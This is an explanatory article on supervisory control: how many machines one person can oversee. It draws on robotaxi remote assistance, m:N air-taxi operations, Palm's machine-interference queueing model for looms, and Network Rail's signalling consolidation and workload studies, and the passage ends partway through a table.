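# How many automated machines one person can supervise

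## What it means for one person to supervise many machines

When one person supervises many machines, the machines do the routine work and the person steps in when there is a problem they cannot handle, such as a broken thread on a loom, bad weather on a delivery drone's route, or a closed road in front of a driverless taxi. These problems are occasional, so one person can usually look after several machines. The question of how many is more than a century old. Mill owners had to answer it, then railways, and later air forces, mines and robotaxi companies. It has lately come up again for people who run several AI agents at once. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps, largely without step-by-step instructions.

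Engineers call the general arrangement supervisory control. The supervisor plans the work, starts the machine, monitors it, diagnoses problems and intervenes. The balance between these duties varies widely between trades.

Four terms apply across all the trades. A *unit* is one automated thing under supervision, such as a loom, a train, a truck, a drone, a car or an AI agent. The *supervisor* is the person responsible for stepping in when a unit needs help. An *exception* is a situation that a unit cannot settle alone or that a rule requires a person to decide. The *span* is the number of units operating at a given moment divided by the number of supervisors then on duty.

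The aviation notation for the last of these is m:N. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, describe a team of m remote pilots who together manage N aircraft. The span is N divided by m. A traditional flight deck has two pilots for one aircraft.

### Three different jobs

The number of machines one person supervises means little unless we know what the supervisor does. Supervision can involve at least three jobs, which take up a person's time in different ways.

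One way to supervise a machine is to control it continuously. A person who is steering, braking or flying one machine can do nothing else, so they can supervise only one at a time. For road vehicles, the engineering standard SAE J3016 calls this remote driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's definition as "real-time performance of part or all" of the driving task. American rules for small civil drones forbid one person to fly more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations with teams of AI agents, treats that rule as a legal constraint rather than a universal technical limit, but one that reflects how much attention direct control takes.

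Another job is to watch several units that run themselves and notice when one goes wrong. Each extra unit takes some of the person's attention, even when nothing is wrong. An aircraft dispatcher, who follows a flight from departure to arrival, does this kind of work. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) contrasts dispatchers with the robotaxi company's remote staff, who do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles.

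Instead, they answer when a unit sends a request. The car detects that it is in an ambiguous situation, a person supplies information or advice, and the person then returns to a pool to wait for the next request from any car in the fleet. SAE J3016 calls this remote assistance. A unit that sends no requests takes up no attention, which is why this job has the largest spans. It also relies heavily on the unit. The unit has to detect its own problems, since a car that misjudges a situation without detecting the error sends no request, and it needs something harmless to do while it waits. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

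The jobs are not always clearly separated. Shi and colleagues found that some authors treat remote monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, while others treat it as a precondition of driving and assisting. One post can also combine the jobs. Tesla wrote to Markey that its operators work from a queue of help requests but may, as a last resort, drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. While driving, an operator has a span of one, and colleagues handle the rest of the queue.

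Philip Koopman, a critic of the industry, rejects the distinction between drivers and assistants. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe. He may well be right about safety, but the distinction is still needed to work out how many machines one person can handle, because steering a car for ten minutes takes far more work than approving a detour in ten seconds.

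### Four ratios from one fleet

Companies and newspapers often report a number of machines alongside a number of people. Dividing the first by the second usually doesn't give the span, which is the number of machines one person supervises. For example, a hypothetical company might own 600 vehicles, with 400 running at the moment, and employ 60 supervisors, with 15 on duty.

| | Per supervisor on the payroll (60) | Per supervisor on duty (15) |
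|---|---|---|
| Vehicles owned (600) | 10 | 40 |
| Vehicles running (400) | 6.7 | 26.7 |

All four figures are correct for the same fleet at the same moment, though the largest is six times the smallest. Only 26.7 is the span, because each of the other three includes people at home, vehicles in the depot, or both.

The figure of 40 is the one to watch for, because companies are most likely to publish the two numbers behind it. Waymo reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, which Axios, in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), described as 70 agents "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis". That is 43 vehicles per agent, but the fleet count includes idle vehicles, so the actual span was lower by the share that stood idle.

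In the example, 60 people are on the payroll and 15 are on duty at a time, a ratio of four to one, which is about what round-the-clock work requires. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, alternating between weeks of four shifts and weeks of three, which averages 42 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so one post needs four people, before any allowance for holidays, illness or training.

People counted as on duty are not always working, either. At May Mobility, another of the companies that replied to Markey, most remote staff are present from 9:45 in the morning until 6:00 in the evening and actively work for 6 hours and 55 minutes of that time. If the invented company gave its people the same breaks, an average of between 12 and 13 of the 15 would be at their desks, each with about 32 running cars. The span also changes with the time of day. At four in the morning, the same fleet might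 have 90 cars out and six people on duty, a span of 15.

Where supervisors work as a pool, a span of 27 cars is an average over the group. No supervisor has 27 cars of their own, and you can't tell from the average which car any one of them will deal with next.

### How busy the supervisor is

Even a correctly counted span leaves open whether the person is idle or swamped. For that one needs *utilisation*, the share of working time in which a supervisor is busy with interventions. On average it is the product of three numbers:

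utilisation = units per supervisor × requests per unit per hour × hours per request

Suppose a person supervises 20 units, each unit sends one request every two hours, and each request takes three minutes to handle. The person's utilisation is then 20 units × 0.5 requests per hour × 0.05 hours per request = 0.5, so they are busy for half of every hour. With 40 units, utilisation would be 1, leaving no pause between requests, and with more than 40 the backlog would grow until the shift ended. If better software halved the number of requests per unit, the same person could supervise 40 units and be no busier than before.

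Saephan and Sadler modeled radio calls using data from an experiment in which twelve licensed pilots managed four or twelve simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. The pilots had to call air traffic control at fixed points along the route. These calls were predictable, and needed a person only because the controllers expected a human voice. In the model, each aircraft generates about 17 calls an hour, and each call takes about 14 seconds, so a pilot with ten aircraft is talking 68% of the time, and a pilot with twelve is talking 80% of the time. In the experiment, pilots with twelve aircraft rated their workload close to the top of the scale.

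Earlier research cited by Saephan and Sadler found that performance suffers when people have too little to do as well as too much, with utilisation below 40% or above 70%. In their model, supervising six to ten air taxis would keep a pilot within that range. They caution that nobody has established that the range holds for this kind of work, and that their model allows no time for switching between calls.

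The formula helps explain why studies disagree about whether the number of units matters. Julie Adams of Oregon State University told a meeting of NASA's m:N Working Group (2025) that pilots at the drone delivery company Wing had almost the same workload whether they supervised 10 or 24 nests, the sites from which the drones fly, although they interacted with the system more often when they had more nests. Each added aircraft brought the air taxi pilots another 17 calls an hour, while an added drone gave the Wing pilots very little extra to do. One group within the m:N Working Group now writes the ratio as m:E:N, where E stands for exceptions, to stress that problems arise between the people and the aircraft and do not result from the number of aircraft alone.

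Outsiders cannot do this calculation for robotaxis. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven companies it had asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Without that figure, the middle term of the formula, a span of 27 could leave a supervisor bored or overloaded. The companies do track it. Zoox told the senator that it monitors its staff's utilisation in real time and, if necessary, calls in more people, moves sessions to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service.

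### What a larger span saves

Companies have one person supervise many machines mostly to save on wages. The cost of supervising one unit for an hour is the supervisor's hourly wage divided by the span, the number of units that person supervises. At a hypothetical wage of $30, a span of one costs $30 per unit per hour, so a company that replaces each driver with a remote driver saves nothing. A span of 10 lowers the cost to $3, a saving of 90%. Raising the span to 20 lowers it to $1.50, which saves another 5% of the original cost, and going on to 40 saves another 2.5%.

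Most of the savings therefore come from the first few increases in span, but companies may still want to go beyond ten units per supervisor. A fleet of 400 running cars needs 40 supervisors on duty at a span of 10 and 20 at a span of 20. With four people on the payroll for each post, that saves 80 salaries. Each further doubling saves half as much as the one before and, if the units are no more reliable, adds twice as much work for each supervisor. At the request rate of the earlier example, a supervisor's utilisation rises from 25% at 10 units to 50% at 20 and 100% at 40.

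### What stands in the way

Utilisation is an average, and several of the things that limit a span do not show up in it.

Workload, the combined mental strain of a supervisor's tasks, can become too much even when the units largely run themselves. *GURU* cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds and the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Queues form because requests arrive irregularly. In Saephan and Sadler's model, the average wait rises from 6 seconds with four aircraft to 56 seconds with twelve. Attention is a limit because a supervisor who turns from unit to unit can lose situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening around a unit, what it means and what will follow. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for drone fleets, links this danger to growing fleet size. Latency, the time a signal takes to travel between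 unit and supervisor, restricts which jobs a person can do remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no established threshold for remote assistance. Correlated exceptions are problems that hit many units together because of a shared cause, such as a storm or a failed network. A fleet that normally sends 200 requests an hour may then send 200 in a minute to the same 15 people.

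## One weaver and many looms: the first mathematics of shared attendance, 1890s to 1950s

In the 1830s a weaver minded one power loom, or two at most. By the early 1890s the average in Lancashire was about four, according to Schulze-Gaevernitz's *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent*. A weaver in Massachusetts often had six to eight, while in Germany hardly anyone had more than two. The weaver had to refill the shuttle whenever its thread ran out and watch for breaks in the warp, the lengthwise threads of the cloth.

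The Northrop loom took over much of this work. It refilled its own shuttle while running and stopped when a warp thread broke. Its maker, the Draper Company of Massachusetts, began taking orders in June 1894, and the first complete looms started running in customers' mills early the next year. Draper (1907), in *Labor-Saving Looms*, claimed that one weaver could easily run 24 of them, compared with six to ten plain looms in America and four in England. *Labor-Saving Looms* is a sales catalogue, but other figures from the time are fairly close. Massachusetts labour statisticians reported 16 to 20 per weaver in southern mills in 1905. The US Tariff Board found in 1912 that 20 was common and that some weavers had 28 (reprinted in Fetter, *Some Findings On Cotton Manufactures Part 2*).

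The Board also explained why, in an extract in Fetter's *Cotton Mill Efficiency And Machinery*. If a loom stops itself when a thread breaks, the weaver needs to watch it less and can attend to more looms. Much of the job had changed from watching looms to responding when they stopped. For the same cloth in the same mill, weaving labour cost 2.8 cents a pound on automatic looms and 4.6 cents on plain ones.

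Owners kept raising the number of looms per weaver. South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Stretch-out* describes Charles Putnam, a veteran weaver who tended 26 looms until efficiency experts came to his mill in 1927 and tripled his workload. Managers gave some simpler tasks to lower-paid workers, but they also fined weavers for defects, and by 1930 Putnam's pay had dropped substantially. Strikes spread through the state's mills in 1929. A legislative committee blamed, among other things, measures that put "more work on the employees than they can do".

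In Lancashire the dispute was over far fewer looms per weaver. A few mills in Burnley began trying eight looms per weaver in 1928. Cottontown's *Crisis in the Industry* describes the four-week lockout that ended in February 1931 and the strike in the late summer of 1932. North West Labour History's *The Calling of the 1932 Cotton Strike* puts the number of strikers at over 150,000. The settlement made six looms per weaver the main system. Weavers took home about 20% more pay for running 50% more looms, so their wage per loom fell by about a fifth.

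The number of looms is a poor measure of a weaver's work. Strong yarn breaks less often than weak yarn, and a weaver who only mends threads deals with each stop faster than one who also cleans and carries. Mills often found a workable number by trial. Textile World's *The Country And The Industry Pull Out Of The Depression* retells how a superintendent suggested that a southern weaver with 24 looms try 60. That was too many, but she could handle 55.

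### Machine interference

*Nomination and commentary on 'Machine interference'* (2023) points out that a weaver with a single loom can attend to every stop immediately, so the loom's efficiency is very high. When a weaver has several looms, one may stop while the weaver is busy with another, and it stands idle until the weaver is free. Engineers called this extra idle time machine interference. Predicting it requires knowing how often machines stop, how long each repair takes and how often the stops overlap.

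In 1933 the Soviet mathematician Khintchine studied how long machines stand still on average, in *Über die mittlere Dauer des Stillstandes von Maschinen*. Some engineers borrowed a formula from the telephone exchange, where callers wait for a shared line much as looms wait for a weaver. Conny Palm, a Swedish telephone engineer, produced the solution that lasted in 1947. In Britain, H. Ashcroft published a solution for one operator in 1950, and F. Benson and D. R. Cox extended the theory in 1951 to teams of operators and to machines with more than one kind of breakdown.

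Nagachandran (1976), in *The Economic Assignment of Men to Machines*, lists the assumptions of Palm's model:

- All the machines stop equally often per hour of running.
- All the attendants are equally skilled.
- Running times follow an exponential distribution. A machine that has run for three hours is no more likely to stop in the next minute than one that has just restarted.
- Repair times also follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long.
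- All these times are independent of one another.
- The system has settled into a steady state, so the averages no longer drift.

The model also leaves out walking. Other researchers modeled walking separately, using an attendant who goes round the machines in a fixed order and inspects each one.

### The queue, step by step

Suppose one attendant tends N machines. A running machine stops *a* times an hour on average, and the attendant, while working, restarts *b* machines an hour. Let n be the number of machines stopped at a given moment, including the one under repair, and let p(n) be the share of time that exactly n are stopped.

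When n machines are stopped, the other N − n are running, so new stops occur at a rate of (N − n)a per hour. As long as anything is stopped, restarts occur at a rate of b per hour. Over a long period, the number of stopped machines must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back from n + 1 to n. Hence:

(N − n) × a × p(n) = b × p(n + 1)

Write r for a/b, the repair work that one hour of running creates. The equation then gives each share from the one before it. p(1) is N × r × p(0), p(2) is N × (N − 1) × r² × p(0), and in general:

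p(n) = N × (N − 1) × … × (N − n + 1) × rⁿ × p(0)

All the shares must add up to 1, which fixes p(0), the share of time in which nothing is stopped:

p(0) = 1 / [1 + N × r + N × (N − 1) × r² + … + N! × rᴺ]

The attendant is idle only when no machine is stopped, so utilisation is 1 − p(0), and the number of restarts per hour, X, is b × (1 − p(0)).

The wait follows from Little's law, a general rule that the average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they pass through it multiplied by the average time each one spends there. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) applies the rule to this model. With N machines and X restarts an hour, each machine restarts once every N/X hours on average. It runs for 1/a of those hours and is under repair for 1/b, and it spends the rest waiting:

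mean wait = N/X − 1/a − 1/b

### Ten, twenty and thirty machines

Suppose each machine stops once per running hour and takes three minutes to fix. Then a is 1, b is 20 and r is 0.05. For ten machines, the terms in the brackets are 1, 0.5, 0.225, 0.09, 0.0315 and so on, which add up to 1.859. So p(0) is 1/1.859, or 0.538, and the attendant is busy 46% of the time. That makes 20 × 0.462 = 9.24 restarts an hour, so each machine restarts every 10/9.24 hours, or 64.9 minutes. Subtracting 60 minutes of running and three of repair leaves a mean wait of 1.9 minutes.

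The same steps give the other rows.

| Machines | Attendant busy | Machines running, on average | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 9.2 | 1.9 minutes |
| 15 | 67% | 13.4 | 4.2 minutes |
| 20 | 84% | 16.8 | 8.3 minutes |
| 25 | 95% | 19.0 | 16.0 minutes |
| 30 | 99% | 19.8 | 27.8 minutes |

Going from ten machines to twenty makes the attendant less than twice as busy, but a stopped machine waits more than four times as long on average. The attendant's day alternates between spells of work and rest. With ten machines, the average spell of work lasts about five minutes and the average pause six. With twenty, the spell of work lasts 16 minutes and the pause three. With thirty, the attendant works for nearly four hours at a stretch and then rests for two minutes. Stops cluster by chance, and the pauses allow the attendant to clear one cluster before the next begins. Once the pauses have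 almost gone, a machine that stops nearly always joins a queue. An eleventh machine adds 21 seconds to the mean wait, a twenty-first adds 72 seconds, and a thirty-first adds 2 minutes 44 seconds, which is almost the length of a repair.

The queue does not grow without limit, because a stopped machine cannot stop again. If all twenty machines ran all the time, they would produce 20 stops an hour, enough to keep the attendant busy 100% of the time. But about three are stopped at any moment, and the other 17 keep the attendant busy only 84% of the time. The stopped machines lighten the attendant's load but reduce output. With thirty machines, a third are stopped on average, so the last ten add only three to the number running.

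Whether that is worth it depends on what machines and people cost. If an hour of the attendant's time costs as much as ten machine-hours, and a machine costs the same whether it is running or idle, the cost per hour of running time is lowest at 20 machines. If the attendant's hour costs only two machine-hours, the best number is 14 or 15, and if it costs fifty, the best number is still only 26. High wages justify giving each person more machines, but in this example they make little difference beyond the mid-twenties, because the attendant has no time left.

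### When every repair takes the same time

Exponential repair times are convenient for the mathematics but not always realistic. Ashcroft solved the case in which every repair takes exactly the same time as well. His result uses Y, the average number of machines that the attendant restarts in one unbroken spell of work:

machines running, on average = 1 / [r + 1/(N × Y)]

With exponential repair times, Y is 1 + (N − 1)r + (N − 1)(N − 2)r² and so on, ending with (N − 1)! × rᴺ⁻¹, and the formula agrees with Palm's. With constant repair times, a product of terms such as (eʳ − 1) and (e²ʳ − 1) replaces each power of r, where e is the base of natural logarithms. For the twenty machines in the example, Y is 5.3 with exponential repair times and 6.9 with constant ones.

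Nagachandran simulated several distributions of repair times and concluded that the choice of distribution makes no significant difference. That is roughly true of output. If every repair takes exactly three minutes, an average of 17.5 of the twenty machines are running, compared with 16.8 in the exponential model. The mean wait for repair changes much more, from 8.3 minutes in the exponential model to 5.7. A mill owner who sells cloth can ignore the difference, but it matters more where a stopped machine does harm while it waits, since a few very long repairs can delay all the machines waiting behind them.

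### Three attendants and sixty machines

Suppose the mill has sixty of these machines and three attendants. It can give each attendant twenty machines, or let all three look after all sixty. Under the second arrangement, whoever is free goes to the machine that has waited longest.

The derivation needs one change. With one machine stopped, one attendant is at work and restarts occur at rate b. With two stopped the rate is 2b, and with three or more it is 3b. So for up to three stopped machines, the balance is:

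(N − n) × a × p(n) = (n + 1) × b × p(n + 1)

Beyond that, 3b replaces (n + 1) × b. For N = 60 and the same stop and repair rates, the results are as follows.

| | Twenty machines each | Sixty machines shared |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 8.3 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Machines running, on average | 50.5 | 53.6 |
| Attendants busy | 84% | 89% |

Sharing halves the wait with the same people, machines and repairs, because no attendant is ever idle while a machine waits. When each attendant has a separate group, 38% of the time at least one is idle while a machine waits in another group. Sharing does make the attendants work slightly harder, because machines that wait less run more and so stop more often.

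A mill could instead use the gain to give each attendant more machines. Three attendants can share 68 machines, nearly 23 each, with a mean wait of 7.8 minutes, slightly shorter than when each tended twenty alone. A larger pool does better still, but there is a limit. Even if no machine ever waited, each would need three minutes of attention every 63 minutes, so 21 machines would take all of one attendant's time. With more than 21 machines per attendant, some waiting is unavoidable, however large the pool.

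By 1976, Nagachandran described it as well known that attendants who share all the machines keep more of them running than the same number of attendants with separate groups. The calculation assumes that any attendant can fix any machine equally fast and loses no time getting there. Sixty looms take up a lot of floor, so a weaver who has to cross the shed for every broken thread loses some of the gain from pooling. Benson and Cox also analysed teams in which each member handles only one type of breakdown. One specialist can then be idle while machines wait for another, as with separate groups. Pooling suits remote work better than it suited the mill because remote attendants don't have to walk between machines.

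### Independent stops

Most of Palm's assumptions can be relaxed with some extra work. Ashcroft changed the assumption about repair times, and Benson and Cox allowed several kinds of breakdown. Joffe (1971), in *On the Productivity of Machines Tended by a Single Operator*, used a more flexible family of distributions for repair times but still assumed that the machines' running times were independent.

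The derivation assumes from its first step that machines stop independently. It sets the rate of new stops equal to the number of running machines multiplied by a, so a stop on one machine doesn't make a stop on another more likely. This is a reasonable approximation for broken threads, though a batch of weak yarn could make it less accurate. Independence is also why one person can look after twenty machines, because the stops are spread out over the hour. In the worked example, all twenty machines would be stopped at the same moment for a total of about one hour in 31,000 years. A power cut, however, stops them all at once. If each machine then needs its usual three-minute restart, the attendant takes an hour to restart them all, and the average machine waits 28.5 minutes for attention, even though the model predicts that the attendant is idle 16% of the time.

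## Railway signalling: from thousands of signal boxes to a dozen control centres

A railway signaller decides which train goes where and in what order. Unlike a weaver's looms, each train has its own driver, and the railway has automated the setting of routes. Before a train can cross a junction, the points (short lengths of movable rail) must be in the right position and the signals must clear. For most of railway history, a signaller did this by hand for every train. In many modern control centres, software does it, and the signaller intervenes only when something deviates from the timetable. Network Rail, which runs Britain's main lines, planned to use the time saved to have far fewer signallers control much larger areas, but it has only partly done so.

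### From levers to screens

In the oldest signal boxes the signaller pulls levers, and wires carry the pull to the points and signals outside. Most boxes controlled only a few miles of railway. A safety device called an interlocking stops the signaller from setting two trains on conflicting routes.

Signalling began to move away from levers in the 1950s, when the entrance-exit panel appeared, according to Balfe, Sharples and Wilson in *Impact of Automation*. The panel is a track diagram with buttons. The signaller presses one button where a route begins and another where it ends, and the equipment moves all the points in between. Without levers, signallers could control a large area from one room. Rail Engineer's *National Operating Strategy unveiled* describes the panel boxes of the 1960s to 1980s, where "area controllers" sat behind the signallers and made the larger decisions about which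 trains had priority.

Computer screens and automatic route setting (ARS) followed in the 1980s. ARS software uses the timetable and the position of every train in its area to set each route as a train approaches. If two trains need the same junction, it selects which goes first.

Enlarging a signaller's area increases the number of trains they supervise at once, even if no more trains run. If 16 trains an hour each take ten minutes to pass through, then by Little's law the signaller has between two and three trains at a time on average. If the area is four times as long, each train takes 40 minutes and the average rises to nearly eleven.

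### The plan of 2011

British Railways inherited about 10,000 signal boxes in 1948, according to Network Rail's *What happens to signal boxes when they retire?*. RailStaff's *Network Rail plans signal consolidation*, from 2011, gives the same figure for a century earlier, so it is at best approximate. By 2011 just over 800 boxes and centres remained. Network Rail proposed to replace nearly all of them with 14 Rail Operating Centres, and later reduced that number to 12.

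Railnews' *4,000 jobs to go in Network Rail signalling revolution* put the cost at £1.1 billion and the eventual saving at £250 million a year. Four-fifths of the work was due to be finished by 2030. A single centre at Didcot would control the Great Western lines from London to Penzance.

Railnews expected a future workforce of 2,000, and RailStaff expected a fall from 5,500 to about 1,700 over 15 years. Network Rail Consulting's *Operations Development* promised a cut from 5,600 to fewer than 1,500. If each round-the-clock post needs four people, 1,500 staff would keep at most 375 on duty at once across Britain.

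Nine years later most of those jobs still existed. *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020), a report by the government's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), counted about 500 boxes and centres and around 5,200 signalling staff. The number of locations had fallen by more than a third and the number of staff by about 5%, though the headcounts may not cover exactly the same jobs. About 60% of the locations still had lever frames, just under a third mainly used panels, and the rest mainly used screens. The screen-based centres had an average of about five workstations each, and the largest had up to 15.

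The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), wrote in *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) that the control centres were gradually taking over a significant portion of the main line, but that Network Rail had "stopped short of a complete migration".

One reason is that old equipment can last a very long time. Network Rail makes a separate business case for each route, weighing the equipment's remaining life and maintenance cost against the staff savings and the gain in punctuality. Five lever frames at Stockport, dating from the 1880s, still had many years of life left when Rail Engineer described the plan, so their transfer could wait until the late 2020s. Merseyrail, a mostly self-contained suburban network around Liverpool, had fairly modern electronic equipment and little to gain from joining a larger area, so its transfer would come in the 2030s.

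Each transfer also takes a lot of work. When York took over two nineteenth-century boxes at Middlesbrough, engineers renewed about six miles of signalling equipment and every signaller went through 72 hours of training, according to Rail UK's *Railway signals in Middlesbrough now controlled from York after successful reliability upgrade*. ORR's *Rail regulator* (2026) reported in July that inflation had since forced Network Rail to cut its plans for renewing the railway in the period to March 2029. Control often moves from a box when its equipment needs replacing, so fewer renewals will probably mean fewer transfers.

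### What is left when the routes set themselves

Much of a signaller's work comes from people who are not on trains. At some farm crossings, a driver with a vehicle or livestock must telephone the signaller for permission to cross. The signaller has to establish which crossing the call comes from, what is going across and how long it will take. Callers can be vague about this, and one described a 60.5-tonne articulated lorry as a "wagon". The signaller must then judge from the display whether a train will get there first. RAIB found that signallers mostly learn these judgements from experience and from each other.

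Engineering work brings more calls. Track workers ask for a line blockage, a promise that no train will enter a stretch of track while they are on it. The signaller must find a gap between trains, fill in a form, hold the signals at red and place reminders on the controls. Signallers told RAIB that this could take longer than the work on the track. Several short blockages are therefore harder to handle than one long one, and many locations allow each signaller only one at a time. Busier timetables add to the difficulty, because more trains wear out the track faster and leave fewer gaps for repairs.

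Signallers also monitor level crossings by camera, checking a screen to make sure nobody is trapped between the barriers before letting a train through. Shanahan, Gregory and Lowe noted in *Signaller workload exploration and assessment tool (sweat)* (2009) that signallers who moved to area centres were often given extra crossings to watch this way.

ARS does none of this work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a signaller sets six routes for each of 12 trains an hour, at ten seconds a route, and deals with six calls an hour at three minutes each. Routes take up 20% of the hour and calls 30%, a utilisation of 50%. ARS then takes over nine routes in ten, and utilisation falls to 32%. The railway therefore merges the area with a second one of the same kind. Routes now take 4% of the hour and calls 60%, so the signaller is busy for 64% of the time, nearly all of it on the telephone. If a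 breakdown then makes ARS useless for an hour, routes need 40% of the hour and calls 60%, which leaves no time for extra calls about the breakdown.

Real disruption does bring more calls. When signalling equipment fails, it usually stops trains. To get them moving again, the signaller speaks to each driver and gives permission to pass a red signal, with few of the usual technical safeguards. In August 2015 a fault near Spalding in Lincolnshire forced an attendant to work the barriers at one level crossing by hand and held the signal before another crossing, Tinsley's, at red. The signaller, in a control centre at Lincoln, arranged for the attendant to lower the barriers at the first crossing and authorised a train to proceed, but forgot to lower the barriers at Tinsley's. The train went over Tinsley's while the barriers were still coming down, but a car had stopped at the flashing lights.

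Signallers in small boxes can come under pressure too. At Heaton Norris, a lever-frame box near Stockport, a freight train broke down in December 2017 and kept the signals for two passenger trains at red. Under growing pressure, the signaller told both drivers to pass them without noticing that the points would send one train into the path of the other. One driver stopped in time, and the trains narrowly missed each other.

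### Workload in the accident record

RAIB studied both incidents, among others, for its 2020 investigation. It gathered 39 investigation reports and 298 entries from Network Rail's daily logs, visited four signalling locations and interviewed signallers there. In the 39 reports, workload was the third most common factor, after equipment and what RAIB called experiential knowledge, the informal know-how of experienced signallers. RAIB concluded that Network Rail's management of workload did not fully reflect the mental demands of modern centres. It also found that signallers are especially vulnerable when work suddenly picks up after a quiet spell.

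Of the 333 incidents that RAIB could sort by type of box, 302 involved line blockages or level crossings. RAIB had chosen kinds of incident in which the signaller's decision is the main safeguard, so that share doesn't measure how dangerous each task is. Lever-frame boxes made up about 60% of locations but had only a fifth of the incidents. This is only weak evidence that levers are safer, because a screen-based centre covers far more track and RAIB had no reliable count of crossings or traffic to correct for this.

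The clearest case of a signaller's view of a large area contributing to an accident is the 2016 collision at Hockham Road, where a train hit a tractor and trailer at a farm crossing. The shift supervisor at the workstation had not noticed the train and gave the tractor driver permission to cross. ORR attributes this partly to a poor overview of the area, because the new installation had four workstations instead of the six an assessment had recommended. RAIB describes these as display screens, not workstations, and adds that the signallers had asked for more screens than they got. After the accident, Network Rail installed more screens than the signallers had originally requested.

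### Six signallers and a closed platform

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested how much work ARS saves. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, used a training simulator of their own area. Each ran the same half hour of timetable three times, once with ARS setting the routes, once setting every route by hand, and once with auto-routes, a simpler system that sends every train along a fixed path unless the signaller cancels it. After 15 minutes the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. Every two minutes the signallers rated their workload from 1 (not demanding) to 9 (too demanding).

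| | Workload, normal running | Workload, platform closed | Punctuality score, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Auto-routes | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| By hand | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |

ARS made the work easier in both halves. Even with a platform closed, signallers using ARS reported less workload than those working by hand with nothing wrong. But the closure added 1.9 points to reported workload with ARS, compared with about 1.1 with either of the other methods. Signallers who set routes by hand had been doing so all along, but those using ARS had to resume the task in the middle of a problem. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the increase with ARS came partly from the effort of rebuilding situation awareness.

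Suppose planners enlarge an ARS area until normal running feels as busy as working by hand did in the experiment, a rating of 4.4. If a closed platform still adds 1.9 points, the signaller's rating rises to 6.3, above the level the scale calls "very busy". This estimate is rough and probably too low, because a larger area would have more trains to divert.

The experiment also left out much of what makes disruption hard to manage. The researchers minimised telephone calls, which could have masked the effect of the automation, and avoided faults that would have required special safety rules. The disruption lasted only 15 minutes. With six participants, the size of the differences is uncertain, although the three methods ranked in the same order for workload throughout. Two of the six participants achieved better punctuality with auto-routes than with ARS.

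With ARS, signallers spent an average of about six minutes in each quarter of an hour sitting back and watching the screens, compared with about 20 seconds when they set routes by hand. Once the platform closed, they also placed many more reminders on the signals. A reminder is a safety device that prevents anyone from setting a route over a piece of track. Because it also stops ARS from doing so, signallers use it to direct the software, which gives them few other controls.

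Field studies help explain why they need to. Balfe, Wilson and colleagues, in *Structured observations of automation use*, recorded every five seconds whether signallers at various locations were intervening, monitoring, communicating, planning or doing nothing. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Understanding is key*, watched experienced signallers in four centres for 90 minutes to study their trust in the automation. Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, combined such observations with interviews. How often signallers intervened was related to some aspects of their trust in ARS. Signallers complained that ARS worked from poor timetable data and coped badly with disruption. They also found it hard to predict because it gave them little information about what it would do.

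### How to set a limit before merging areas

Network Rail's *National Operating Procedure (NOP) 3.37* (2019) covers workload assessments when the demands on a signaller change. Many of the assessment tools, which measure quite different things, came out of work with the University of Nottingham between 1999 and 2008.

The Integrated Workload Scale is the nine-point scale from the ARS experiment. Signallers use it to rate how hard they feel they are working, minute by minute, so it picks up short peaks that an hourly average would hide. It can only be used while someone is doing the job, either in a real signal box or in a simulator.

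An assessor can complete the Operational Demand Evaluation Checklist without a signaller at the controls. The assessor enters the features of an area into a spreadsheet, such as the number of trains, points, signals and level crossings, the line speeds and the usual disruptions. The spreadsheet rates each as a high, medium or low source of workload. Marshall and Murphy (2017), in *How Useful Are Cardboard Mock-Ups?*, explain that an ideal area would have roughly equal proportions of the three. The checklist is therefore useful for comparing areas, but it doesn't give a maximum number of trains. It also relies on totals, even though ten trains in a quarter of an hour are much harder to handle than ten spread over an hour.

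Timeline methods deal with the clustering. The assessor lists every task that a timetable will generate, with its start time and duration, and calculates the signaller's utilisation, or the share of time occupied, minute by minute. Some versions also score how much seeing, hearing, physical action and thinking each task requires. Marshall and Murphy report that one of these models, ATLAS, matched signallers' own ratings well for seeing, hearing and physical action but poorly for thinking. As ARS removes the physical actions, thinking makes up more of the signaller's remaining work.

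Marshall and Murphy's 2002 study assessed a plan to merge three lever-frame boxes at Lincoln, and possibly a fourth, into one box with a panel. In the first stage, signalling managers moved paper trains over a track diagram to represent a busy quarter of an hour and estimated the workload on a ten-point scale, where 10 means giving up the task. They rated the workload for one signaller working alone at 9, which ruled out that option.

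For the second stage the researchers built the new signal box out of cardboard at full size. Two signalling managers worked it for an hour while the researchers moved stick-on trains along the panel every minute. The manager in charge of the main Lincoln area gave these ratings, the first on a more detailed scale from 0 to 100:

| Trains in 15 minutes | Overall workload (0–100) | Ten-point rating |
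|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 3 |
| 4 | 72 | 5 |
| 5 | 82 | 7 |
| 6 | 82 | 7 |

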